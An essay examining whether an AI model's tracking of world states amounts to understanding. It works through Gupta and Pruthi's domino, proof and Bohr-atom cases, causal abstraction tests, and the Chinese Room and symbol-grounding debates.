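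The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is another of Dennett's examples and is very close to the domino computer. It takes place on a grid whose cells are either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step. With any other number, it is off. Someone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the future of the grid perfectly.

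Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can work out that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares down and 100 across, without calculating the steps in between. In principle, someone could even build a computer that plays chess against itself out of gliders and other shapes, though it might take around ten trillion cells. Anyone who realized that the computer was playing chess could guess what would happen next by looking for a good move. Someone who hadn't thought of chess would almost certainly find the display baffling, even though they could predict every cell.

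The shortcuts can fail, since stray cells may break up a glider and the chess program may choose a bad move. Cell-by-cell calculation avoids these errors, just as the domino tracker gets 841 right. Dennett thinks that how much error to accept for a simpler description depends partly on one's purposes, for example on how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation is practical. On this view there may be no single right level for the domino computer, but a system that can describe it only at the lowest level can't choose another.

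### Causes that fit their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes the problem with too much detail more exactly. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause is *proportional* to its effect when it contains neither too much nor too little detail.

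Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, turns this into a test. One possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been another shade of red, such as crimson. A proportional cause must screen off more detailed versions of itself and must not be screened off by any less detailed version.

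There are at least three things one could cite about the input to explain why the domino stays up:

- *It is 641.* This is too specific. With 643, another prime, the domino would also have stayed up.
- *It is odd.* This is too general. The number 649 is odd, but it knocks the domino down.
- *It is prime.* This fits, at least for inputs from 100 to 800. Every prime in that range leaves the domino standing and every other number knocks it down.

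By this standard, a complete list of which dominoes fell and when has far too much detail, because a run with 643 would have produced a different list but still left the domino standing.

Philosophers disagree about how much this test shows. A moderate view is that proportional causes are preferable. Yablo holds the stronger view that it is false to say scarlet caused Sophie to peck. Applied to the dominoes, the stronger view would cast doubt on the sensible statement that the domino stayed up because its neighbor did. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that nobody should rely on proportionality to defend higher-level causes. Gupta and Pruthi need only the moderate view, because their argument requires that someone who can't identify the proportional cause is missing something. This can be true even if the detailed cause is also a cause.

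One can also accept "641 is prime" as an explanation without supposing that numbers physically move the dominoes. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, finds no way around Hofstadter's domino argument and calls it arbitrary to treat physical explanations as more fundamental. It also complains that Hofstadter later abandons the argument by saying that physical law alone determines how matter behaves. But that claim seems compatible with the argument. The dominoes do all the pushing, and the arithmetic explains why no push reaches the divisor stretch in this arrangement.

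### Could primality be one of the states?

One objection is that the argument gives the world model the wrong states. If the tracker also had a state for "the input is prime" and rules linking it to the dominoes, it could give the better explanation. Gupta and Pruthi reply that allowing such states would make the theory unfalsifiable, because whenever a system with a world model failed to understand something, a defender could add a more abstract state and say that the system had lacked the right one. They also consider the move circular, because it amounts to saying that world models capture understanding if we put understanding into the states.

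The complaint about falsifiability is fair when someone picks the states only after seeing a failure. It doesn't apply to the claim that a particular network has a state for primality and uses it to predict the dominoes, because that claim could easily turn out to be false. Researchers already accept abstract states such as "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, and these labels didn't make the hypothesis of an internal board harder to test.

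Reviewers for AAAI-26, an AI conference, raised related problems with the paper. One argued that the paper itself is circular, in that it defines world models narrowly and then finds that they fall short because of that definition. In a reply included in the published reviews, Gupta and Pruthi said they had fixed the level of abstraction to match earlier research, since a theory that allows any level is too vague to refute.

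Earlier research may not settle the right level of description for a domino computer. Researchers who study Othello ignore the grain of the wooden board because it makes no difference to the game. By the same reasoning, researchers who wanted to predict the computer's results could ignore most facts about individual dominoes and track which loops have found a divisor. Gupta and Pruthi chose single dominoes because they are the recognizable objects in the scene. That is a natural choice, but it isn't the only one that fits their definition of a world model.

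Another reviewer turned the charge of unfalsifiability back on Gupta and Pruthi. Unless they say what they mean by "understanding", no result could disprove the claim that an AI model lacks it. This is a weakness in the paper's general conclusion, but it matters less for the dominoes, because there they specify what the person grasps, and one can ask whether a system grasps it too.

A third reviewer suggested that a network could contain a law such as gravitation in its parameters without expressing it as a human-readable formula. The same might be true of primality. This is a good reason not to require a written definition of "prime" inside the network, but we then need another way to tell whether the state is there.

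The charge of circularity is more serious, though not quite in the form that Gupta and Pruthi give it. One can define primality without mentioning understanding, so adding it as a state isn't circular in itself. But suppose one system tracks only dominoes, another also tracks primality, and both are always right. If only the second can explain why the domino stays standing, the difference must come from which states they track rather than how accurately they track them. Premise 1 doesn't explain what makes some states the right ones.

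A label alone wouldn't be enough either. A tracker could look up "prime" or "not prime" in a table for every input up to 800 and add the label to its record. It could then give the right explanation for 641, but nothing would connect the label to division or to the loops, so it couldn't explain why only the loop for 11 sends a signal when the input is 649.

The domino computer is therefore a counterexample to premise 1 if "states" means the positions of the dominoes. A defender could revise the premise to say that understanding consists in tracking the states that matter to the question, and how they depend on finer-grained states. The revised premise is much more plausible, but it requires much more than researchers test for when they decode a board from a network.

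### How to test for an abstract state

*Causal abstraction* offers a way to check whether a coarse description fits a fine-grained system. It requires a mapping from fine states to coarse ones, and it requires that changes at the two levels agree. In a slightly simplified form of the condition that Méloux and colleagues use,

τ(M after change μ) = E after change ν.

M is the fine-grained system, E is the coarse model, and τ translates states of M into states of E. The change ν applies to E, and μ is any change to M that τ translates into ν. Applying μ to M and then translating with τ should give the same result as applying ν to E directly.

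For the domino network, M contains every domino. E could contain the input number, nine yes-or-no facts about whether each prime divides it, and the final result. The mapping τ computes the number from the count of dominoes in the input stretch, and each yes-or-no fact from the last domino of the corresponding loop. Changing the number in E from 641 to 642 makes 2 and 3 divisors and changes the result to "divisor found". Adding a domino to the input stretch makes the loops for 2 and 3 send signals, and the divisor stretch falls. The two levels agree, and they must agree whether the dominoes are wooden or plastic.

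A more revealing test is to leave 641 in the input stretch and tip over the last domino of the loop for 7 by hand. In E, this corresponds to changing "7 divides the number" to yes, so E predicts that the divisor stretch will fall. It does fall, although 641 is still prime. A coarser model with only the input number and the result could not represent this change, and would wrongly imply that nothing between the two matters.

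That is why Méloux and colleagues insist on also disturbing the parts an explanation leaves out, which they call testing for *faithfulness*. They compared more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Only measures based on interventions that included a test of the omitted parts reliably distinguished the good explanations from the broken ones. The measures that fell short included how well a probe can decode the explanation's variables.

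Researchers could use the same method on an AI model that had learned to predict the dominoes. If they found an internal pattern that seemed to stand for "prime", they could copy it from a run with 643 into a run with 642. If the model uses the pattern as they suspect, it should predict that the divisor stretch stays up and the prime stretch falls, while its record of the input stays at 642 dominoes. If the record also changes to 643, the pattern probably just encoded that number.

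Passing this test wouldn't settle the matter, because such swaps usually check only the model's output, and Méloux and colleagues point out that the steps in between may still not match the explanation. Researchers could also check whether the pattern carries over to other systems. A machine-written review of Gupta and Pruthi's paper, which the conference posted alongside the human ones, proposed tests in which the same abstract property governs dominoes, electronic circuits and grids like the Game of Life. If one pattern stood for primality in all three, it would be hard to dismiss as a summary of how dominoes fall.

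Causal abstraction can test a coarse description, but someone has to propose the description first. Méloux and colleagues built the mappings for their ten systems by hand. An observer who had never heard of prime numbers could use the method on the domino network to rule out "the domino stays up when the input is odd", because 649 knocks it down. The observer could keep ruling out guesses for a long time without thinking of the right one.

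## Understanding a proof and understanding a theory

Mathematicians sometimes confirm that every step of a proof is correct and still have no idea how anyone thought of it. Gupta and Pruthi use this as their second case against the view that understanding consists in tracking states. Their third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom.

State tracking can apply to proofs because a computer can run a proof like a program. Each line is a state, the rules of logic are the transitions, and the theorem is the final state. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts by supposing that some finite list contains them all. It then multiplies the primes on the list and adds 1. The list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives 30,031, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors (59 and 509) are missing from the list. The same happens with any finite list, so none is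 complete. A system that tracked these states could confirm that each follows from earlier ones, and could answer "Why is the theorem true?" by going back through them.

Premise 1 is about physical systems, and a proof isn't one. Gupta and Pruthi reply that working through a proof is a physical process of manipulating symbols. But when a computer runs a proof, the physical system is the computer, and someone can understand the proof without knowing anything about the computer's circuits. The proof example can therefore refute the general claim that all understanding is state tracking, but it is relevant to premise 1 only if a similar problem arises for physical systems.

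### Checking the steps and seeing the plan

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some people feel they have understood a proof once they have checked each step. But most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Until they know, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example in which two correct proofs of the same theorem differ in this way. The theorem is that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 4 + 1 and 13 = 9 + 4, and their product is 65 = 49 + 16. One proof is a line of school algebra:

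(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone can multiply this out, but Avigad finds that the calculation leaves the result mysterious. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are the norms of such numbers, so the product of two of these sums is also a sum of two squares. A program that only checked steps would accept both proofs and give no basis for preferring the second.

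Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. A plan is a tree of intentions. The root is the intention to prove the theorem, and each branch replaces an intention with more specific ones, until only single steps remain. A person who understands the proof can also work out why each replacement was sensible. The order of planning differs from the order of the proof, much as a traveler books the flight before choosing the bus to the airport but takes the bus first.

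They test this on a short proof that James McKay published in 1959. Readers can check the proof and still be puzzled by the set of objects it introduces. McKay's introduction works through the simplest case, where the set is natural to consider, and the proof generalizes that case. Once readers have seen it, they can supply the missing reasons themselves.

In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof. Hamami and Morris sort them into three groups:

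| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Seeing the plan | Outline the proof; separate key steps from routine ones; explain why steps are natural; say where each assumption is needed; relate the proof to a simpler one |
| Checking | Answer doubts and fill in details; suggest more general or weaker versions |
| General skill | Restate the proof in other terms; give examples; calculate something the theorem says exists; connect the proof with a diagram |

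Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model of a proof would lack three of the abilities on Avigad's list: outlining the proof, picking out its key steps and explaining why steps are natural. That alone doesn't show a lack of understanding, because Avigad wrote that a person who understands may have *any* of the abilities on the list. But all three are part of seeing the plan, which is what Poincaré thought most people want.

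### Zagier's proof, worked for 13

Gupta and Pruthi's main example is a proof that many mathematicians can verify but struggle to understand. It proves Fermat's theorem that every prime with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. According to *Sums of Two Squares Visualized*, Roger Heath-Brown found the argument in 1971 and published it 13 years later. Don Zagier condensed it into a single sentence in *A One-Sentence Proof…* (1990).

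The proof starts with the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers for which

x² + 4yz = p.

For p = 13, x can only be 1 or 3. If x is 1, then yz is 3, and if x is 3, then yz is 1. The set is therefore (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).

The rest of the proof uses two *involutions*. An involution is a rule that brings everything back to where it started when someone applies it twice. It therefore divides a set into pairs, apart from any members that it leaves unchanged. Zagier's involution sends (x, y, z) to

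- (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z
- (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y
- (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y.

For 13, this rule exchanges (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged. For any prime of this kind, the rule leaves only (1, 1, (p − 1)/4) unchanged and pairs the other triples, so the size of the set is always odd.

The other involution swaps y and z. The set has an odd number of members, so the swap can't pair them all off and must leave at least one triple unchanged. In that triple y equals z, so 4yz is the square of 2y. For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

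Each step is easy to check. For example, the first line of the rule requires that (x + 2z)² + 4z(y − x − z) equal x² + 4yz, which expanding the terms confirms. But the proof gives no reason for choosing x² + 4yz, and it doesn't seem to explain where the three-line rule comes from.

A reader can see a reason for the set by working backwards from the goal. If an odd prime p is the sum of two squares, one is odd and the other even, so the aim is to write p as x² + (2y)², which is x² + 4y·y. Letting one of the two y's be a different number, z, gives more triples (x, y, z) to work with, and the triples we want are those with y = z. Swapping y and z pairs off all the others, so it is enough to show that the number of triples is odd. A second involution that leaves exactly one triple unpaired would show this.

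In 2007 Alexander Spivak found a picture that explains the second involution too. Each triple (x, y, z) becomes a square of side x with four y-by-z rectangles arranged around it like the sails of a windmill, for a total area of p. The triple (3, 1, 1) gives a three-by-three square with one small square attached to each side. The triple (1, 3, 1) gives one small square surrounded by four strips, each three squares long, and has the same outline. Zagier's rule keeps the outline and changes which square counts as the center. The triple (1, 1, 3) gives a cross, which has only one possible center, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

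A system that tracked only the steps could do more than Gupta and Pruthi suggest. Avigad's list of abilities includes saying where an assumption is needed, for instance that p is prime. The number 21 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but it is not prime, since it equals 3 × 7. It has four triples: (1, 1, 5), (1, 5, 1), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1). Zagier's rule leaves two of them unchanged, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1), so the number of triples is even. The swap pairs them all off, and 21 is not the sum of two squares. A mechanical checker could find the same fault by running the proof on 21 and reporting the first step that fails.

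It could not explain why the set was a natural choice, because that depends on what the mathematician is trying to show, and the states contain only what the proof has shown so far. One could add goals to the states, but this would raise the same question as adding primality to the record of the dominoes.

However, proofs and physical systems differ in a way that limits what this case shows about premise 1. The rules of logic allow an enormous number of next steps at every point in a proof, and a mathematician chooses one, whereas Newton's laws determine how a planet moves. Poincaré's question of why the steps come in this order arises because somebody chose the order, so it has no counterpart for a planet's orbit. There is no plan behind the orbit for a record of the planet's states and the law that governs them to leave out.

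### Proofs that computers have checked

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. Avigad describes *satisfiability solvers*, programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be met at once. If they can't, the solver produces a proof of this. Mathematicians use these programs on combinatorial problems, and some of the proofs are terabytes long. A terabyte holds about a trillion characters, so a person reading 1,000 characters a second without stopping would need about 32 years to read each terabyte.

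The mathematicians who set up such a problem may well understand why they put it in that form, but a program can check the proof without that understanding. It can follow every logical state without a mistake, and few people would say it understands why the theorem is true. This is stronger evidence for Gupta and Pruthi's distinction than a thought experiment, because such programs exist and can record the steps perfectly.

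Formalization, like length, can make a proof hard to understand. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to formalize it by writing out every inference in a strict logical language. Macbeth (2012), in *Proof and Understanding in Mathematical Practice*, notes that fully formalized proofs are usually unintelligible, although mathematicians prove theorems to understand more.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken caused a controversy by using a huge computation to prove that four colors are enough for any map. William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought the controversy arose because mathematicians still wanted a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

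Understanding a proof doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A fully formalized proof can be extremely long, and a single wrong step makes it invalid. Avigad thinks people trust ordinary proofs because they understand them, not because they have checked every inference formally. Someone who knows a proof's plan can often tell that a small mistake is repairable, but may not notice the mistake.

### Models that outline and motivate proofs

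A reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper objected that a program that finds proofs needs more than the rules of logic, because it has to choose among the permitted steps. An advanced version of Google's Gemini had solved five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in four and a half hours, writing its proofs in ordinary language, and the reviewer thought this went beyond verification.

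Language models can be good at suggesting strategies for a proof, an ability that proof checkers lack. Avigad writes that when people ask a chatbot for help with a proof, the answer often gets details wrong but is still useful for its strategy. An early system called Draft, Sketch, and Prove used this strength by having a language model sketch the proof and a conventional program fill in the steps. By April 2026, when Avigad was writing, AI systems were producing new results with only modest human help.

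Avigad thinks that understanding consists of abilities, and that this account should apply equally to students, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians. On this view, a model that can reliably outline new proofs and explain why their steps are natural understands them to that extent. This wouldn't show that understanding is state tracking, because the model would need some grasp of goals as well as a record of the steps. It would support Gupta and Pruthi's suggestion that AI models may come to understand things in other ways. But if Avigad is right, nobody can use the example of proofs to show that current models don't understand them.

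A model's good explanation of a famous proof is weak evidence that it understands the proof. Many articles explain Zagier's proof, so a model might repeat the reason for choosing x² + 4yz without being able to find such a reason itself, as students can after a good lecture. Researchers could instead use a new proof and insert a step that is correct but pointless. A proof checker would accept the step, but a model that had reconstructed the proof's plan should notice that the step contributes nothing. Researchers could also ask the model which step fails without one of the proof's assumptions, and why.

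Another of the paper's reviewers doubted that anyone could measure abilities such as explaining why a step is natural, but mathematics teachers already measure similar ones. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) describes a framework of seven kinds of question that Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues published in 2012. Three kinds cover particular parts of a proof, such as what a term means or what justifies a claim. For the other four, students summarize the whole proof, divide it into parts, illustrate it with examples or apply its method elsewhere. A model that did well only on the first three kinds would resemble a proof checker.

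### Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi's remaining case returns to physics. According to the physics of the early twentieth century, an electron circling a nucleus should give off light continuously, lose energy and fall into the nucleus within about a hundred-billionth of a second. Atoms last longer than this. Another puzzle was that hot hydrogen gives off light only at sharply defined wavelengths, called spectral lines, instead of in a continuous band of colors.

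In 1913 Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits, which he numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that it gives off no light while it stays in one. The energy of each orbit is

Eₙ = −13.6/n² electronvolts.

An electronvolt (eV) is a very small unit of energy. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom releases the difference in energy as light. Level 3 has an energy of −1.51 eV and level 2 has −3.40 eV, so a drop from level 3 to level 2 releases 1.89 eV. Dividing 1,240 by 1.89 gives the wavelength in nanometers, about 656, which is red. A drop from level 4 to level 2 releases 2.55 eV, which gives blue-green light at 486 nanometers. No drop produces a wavelength between these two, so the spectrum has a gap there.

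This theory is easy to describe in terms of states, which are the orbit numbers, and transitions, which are the jumps between orbits. A network that tracked them correctly could predict every line in Bohr's hydrogen spectrum. Gupta and Pruthi argue that it might still not understand the theory, because it might not know what the jumps were supposed to explain.

They take this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that understanding a theory requires understanding its *problem situation*, which includes the problem the theory was meant to solve and the failures of earlier theories that made it a problem. For example, he says that someone who learns Bohr's theory without learning that Bohr invented it to explain spectral lines won't understand it "as a solution of a certain problem situation".

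Taken literally, this is hardly controversial, since nobody can see a theory as the solution to a problem they have never heard of. But Gupta and Pruthi need the stronger claim that someone who has never heard of the problem doesn't understand the theory, or at least doesn't understand it as people normally do.

### Whether understanding a theory requires its history

The stronger claim also changes the subject from the atom to the theory. Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask whether a system S understands a target T, and in their framework the atom and the theory are different targets. Modern quantum mechanics keeps Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen, apart from small corrections, but gives the electron no definite orbit. Physicists therefore understand the atom better than Bohr did, and a perfect record of a real hydrogen atom wouldn't contain his orbits. Nobody designed the atom to solve a problem,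 so Popper's requirement can apply only to theories about it.

Gupta and Pruthi partly anticipate this objection by noting that what people call a mental model of the world is, more precisely, a model of a theory about the world, and that the theory may be out of date. This is a fair point about where people's mental models come from. But someone who uses Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass is thinking about the Sun, which is different from asking why Newton proposed the theory.

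Popper's example also simplifies the history of Bohr's theory. In *The Genesis of the Bohr Atom* (1969), the historians John Heilbron and Thomas Kuhn argued that Bohr began with the problem of why atoms are stable and came to spectral lines late in his work. If understanding the theory required knowing which problem he set out to solve, Popper himself might not understand it, and neither would generations of physics students who learned the textbook story. It is more reasonable to require knowing some problem that the theory solves. Bohr's theory addresses both problems, since it rules out the collapse of the atom and predicts separate spectral lines.

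Hamami and Morris similarly conclude that a reader who reconstructs a sensible plan for a proof understands it, even if the proof's author found it by luck or had a different plan. They add that mathematicians often come to understand a proof much better than its author did. A plan or a problem situation can therefore contribute to understanding even if it isn't historically accurate.

A person can also understand the mechanism in Bohr's theory without knowing either problem. Suppose a student learns how the electric pull of the nucleus and Bohr's restriction on the orbits together determine the energies. The student can then work out what would happen with a different nucleus. If helium loses one electron, the other orbits a nucleus with twice hydrogen's charge. This multiplies every energy by four, so a drop from 3 to 2 releases about 7.56 eV, as ultraviolet light at 164 nanometers. By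 Woodward's standard of answering what-if questions, this student understands a good deal. The student might also meet de Regt's standard, the ability to reason with a theory without exact calculation.

But suppose a teacher asks why Bohr didn't let the electron orbit at any distance. The student can repeat that the theory forbids it, but can't give a reason for the rule. Someone who knows about spectral lines can answer that if every orbit were possible, the electron could release any amount of energy between certain limits, and the lines would blur into a continuous band. Similarly, someone who knows about the stability problem can say why Bohr assumed that an electron in orbit gives off no light. Without these reasons, his assumptions look as arbitrary as the set in Zagier's proof.

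Popper's claim is partly right, because explaining why a model has the form it has takes more than using the model to make predictions. It requires comparing the model with alternatives and knowing where those alternatives fail. A network with a fixed set of energy levels and jumps can't make that comparison, however accurately it tracks them, because the alternatives differ from its model in their rules as well as their states.

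This achievement is too much to require for human-like understanding of every physical system. People can work out which way a gear turns without ever having asked what would happen if the laws of motion were different. The requirement is more reasonable for an AI system that is said to understand a *theory*, as people often expect the same of a physicist.

A machine-written review of Gupta and Pruthi's paper suggests testing whether a model understands a theory by asking questions like "why this assumption rather than that?" Bohr's theory would be a poor choice for such a test, because language models have been trained on textbooks that explain what its energy levels were for. A better test would use an invented set of observations and a theory with one strange assumption, and ask which observations the theory could no longer explain without that assumption.

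## Whether understanding needs contact with the world or conscious experience

More learning could in principle fix the shortcomings in the domino and Bohr cases, since a network might come to represent primality, or the problems a theory solves. Some philosophers think no amount of learning would be enough for understanding. They hold that the numbers inside a computer mean nothing to it, however accurately they track the world, or that understanding consists partly of conscious experience.

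### A table of every conversation

State tracking answers one famous objection to machine intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour's conversation by typing. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so he imagines programmers listing every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. It does the same after each later remark, searching for conversations that start with everything typed so far.

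If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 50 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁵⁰ conversations, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet he thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. The same method would work for a robot, because its senses can receive only finitely many different inputs in a given time. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

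*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the fault in Block's lookup-table machine lies in its linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. If so, someone with an ability-based account of understanding could deny that the machine understands without examining how it works. Block considers the possible fault that a table finished last year can't comment on this week's news. He replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

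Beckmann and Queloz point out that people who see only word statistics in language models are in effect comparing them to this machine. Evidence of state tracking counts against the comparison. Othello-GPT handled an opening that was absent from its training games, and it handled changes to its internal board state that produced positions no game can reach. A table of past games would have no entry for either, so the network evidently computes its moves from a structured state.

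This rules out one giant table, but not a patchwork of small rules, which Othello-GPT seems to use for flipping discs. It also doesn't establish understanding. Block thinks intelligence requires richer processing than searching a table, but admits he can't say much about what that richness consists of.

### The Chinese Room

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff criticize people who call language models "just" next-token predictors without saying what capacity the models lack. The philosopher John Searle did name a missing capacity, arguing that computer programs can't understand the meaning of anything they handle.

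Searle's target was a group of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a representation of what people know about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understand stories.

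Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines being locked in a room without knowing any Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the characters by shape and handing others back. He doesn't know that the batches are background knowledge about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the characters he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer running a program does, and he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

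Adding a world model doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument, because Schank's programs already had something like one, which Searle has in the room as a pile of Chinese characters. The same argument applies to Othello-GPT. Someone with enough time and paper could do all its calculations by hand and might never discover that the numbers had anything to do with a game, even though some of them would encode the board.

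The *systems reply* is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the person, rules and paper together understand Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that he memorizes the rules and does everything in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He adds that if following a program from inputs to outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, because we can describe digestion as information processing too.

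In the memorizing argument, the person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that no process inside them understands it. Suppose someone memorizes Othello-GPT's settings and does its calculations mentally. If a friend asks whether the disc on D5 is black, this person can't answer, although the next number they produce may depend on the disc's color. A process inside a person can thus use a fact that the person can't report. This removes a reason for denying that the system understands, but Searle is right that his opponents also need a reason for asserting it. The interventions on Othello-GPT supply part of that reason. They show that the network uses a record of the board, which distinguishes it from a stomach that somebody has merely chosen to describe as a computer, but they don't show that the record means anything to the network.

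Another reply is to replace the story program with a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which would be state tracking on an enormous scale. Searle responds by imagining that the person in the room opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes that copies the pattern of firing neurons, much as Hofstadter's dominoes copy a calculation. He argues that this system would not understand Chinese either.

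Searle accepts that machines can think. In his view, brains are machines that think because of their particular physical and chemical powers, and other materials might have the same powers. He compares this possibility to whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only experiments can answer.

### What the numbers are about

According to the *robot reply*, a computer needs a body to understand. If it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to real things, such as hamburgers. Searle notes that anyone who says this has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some of the ones he sends back move the legs. He doesn't know where the characters come from or what they do, so he understands no more than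 before.

Many of his critics still think contact with the world is what matters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how Stevan Harnad posed the question in 1990. Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters is defined only by other strings, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

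The problem remains even when a network's internal record has the same structure as the world. A party game could follow the rules of Othello with sixty-four chairs in place of the squares and guests in black or white hats in place of the discs. The same lists of arbitrary labels could record this game, and a network trained on them in the same way would end up with the same settings, so nothing in the network's structure makes its record about discs rather than hats.

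Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point about language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers, though it has never seen most of the things they write about. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version nobody notices the octopus. The question is then whether its messages mean anything except to the person who reads them.

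Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can pass this test of meaning. They begin with how anything in nature comes to be about something else. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, partly because smoke can't be wrong. By contrast, evolution kept some neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges, so detecting edges is their function. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

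Training also keeps internal patterns because of what they do. On this view, a model's Golden Gate Bridge pattern can acquire the function of tracking the bridge through text written by people who have seen it or read about it. Beckmann and Queloz apply this to the altered version of Claude that described itself as the bridge. If the pattern's function is to represent the bridge, its activity in that answer was a mistake and not just unusual.

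Othello-GPT's history also determines what its record is about. The lists of moves came from Othello games, so the record is about discs, even though lists from the party game would have produced an identical network. Many of the games were simulated, but this doesn't matter because, as Chen and colleagues note, a system can have the right kind of contact with a virtual target in a virtual world.

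Requiring contact with the world makes understanding depend heavily on a system's history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in the same internal state. Anyone who thinks it understands only the first Alex is relying on its history, because its internal record and abilities would be the same whichever Alex it had talked to.

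A skeptic can also question what function training gives a pattern. Training on next-token prediction rewards whatever predicts text, including predicting a falsehood that many people write. A pattern's function might then be to track what people write about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. This may be one reason to favor models also trained on people's ratings of their answers, since raters can penalize a fluent answer for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such models as especially good candidates for grounding.

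*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least answer the complaint that a model's internal record is only about other symbols, and it would allow the record to be wrong about the world. It wouldn't satisfy Searle, because the person in his Chinese room would understand no more if the rules had come from training instead of a human author. People who think that meaning depends on a system's history will find his example irrelevant. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

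### Yildirim and Paul against Goddu, Noë and Thompson

Yildirim and Paul (2023) distinguish two kinds of knowledge in *From task structures to world models*. A model has *instrumental knowledge* if it can do a wide range of tasks well enough. *Worldly knowledge*, the ordinary human kind, also requires a world model that preserves the structure of real things and causes.

Researchers asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. The new words would hardly affect someone who pictured the objects. GPT-4 may instead have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for phrases that are rare in its training text. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the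 test is good because it changes the wording without changing the physics.

Yildirim and Paul nevertheless allow that language models can acquire some worldly knowledge. A model has far too few parameters to store all its training text, so it must compress the text, and one efficient way would be to recover the processes the text describes. They cite Othello-GPT as evidence that this can happen. But Othello is a tiny world, the network saw a vast number of games, and every square had its own token, whereas ordinary language isn't divided up this way. Even for colors, which have a simple structure, one study they cite found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how language models represent color words and how people perceive the colors. They expect models to have mostly instrumental knowledge and limited worldly knowledge.

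In 2024 Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected even this in *LLMs don't know anything*. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, people know things and use these tools, and language models belong in the same category as the tools.

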